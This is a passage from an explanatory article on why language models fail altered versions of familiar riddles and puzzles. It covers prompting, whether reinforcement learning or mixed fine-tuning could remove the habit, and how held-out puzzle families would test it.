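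Telling a model not to use memorised solutions can work only if the model detects that it is using one. The researchers changed several instructions at once, so the benefit might also come from the request to check the answer. They refined the prompt by studying failures on benchmark problems, so it may work better on these puzzles than on new ones. They also did not report whether the prompt affected accuracy on the original puzzles.

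### Can training remove the error?

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better on the altered riddles than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both received the same prompt and ran without extended reasoning. This difference between model generations suggests that training matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show what Google changed.

Yan and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning alone would easily fix the error. This kind of training makes successful answers more likely, so the model first has to produce some. They therefore counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right. If a model had an independent 25% chance of success on each attempt, it would solve

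1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

of the problems by this standard. If instead it always solved the same quarter of the problems and never the rest, it would still solve only 25%. Scores on the altered problems remained far below those on the originals even with five attempts, which suggests that the models failed many of the same problems every time.

That is a reason to expect slow progress, but not to rule it out. Developers can make many more than five attempts at each training problem, and they can start with altered problems that the model sometimes solves. The argument also applies only to learning from the model's own successes, whereas supervised fine-tuning can show the model correct solutions it would never have found.

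However, fine-tuning on altered problems can teach a model a new shortcut. If every riddle in the training data has had its trick removed, the model can get them all right by always answering literally, and it would then fail the originals. Mixing originals with altered versions prevents this, because the model has to use the changed detail to tell them apart. For the car wash problem, the training data would likewise need both errands that require the car and errands that do not.

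Training on a mixed set may still improve results only on tests that resemble it. Training on sentence pairs like those in HANS, the word-overlap test, reduced errors on HANS, but this does not show that the models stopped using other shortcuts. Spiesberger and colleagues' murder-mystery training did not improve results on a harder set of detective stories. A model trained on altered riddles could learn only how one group of researchers edits riddles.

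Varied training data is more promising. It helped Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models cope with new names for the moves. Varying the wording might also weaken the links Shaib and colleagues created between subjects and sentence patterns, because a pattern would no longer indicate the subject.

To show that such training removes the habit and not just one instance of it, researchers would need to leave whole families of puzzles out of the training data. They could train on altered riddles and river-crossing puzzles, for example, then test on altered probability problems. The model would have to improve on those without getting worse at the original versions. Lin and colleagues' result does not show this, because the new move names still belonged to the game the models had practised.
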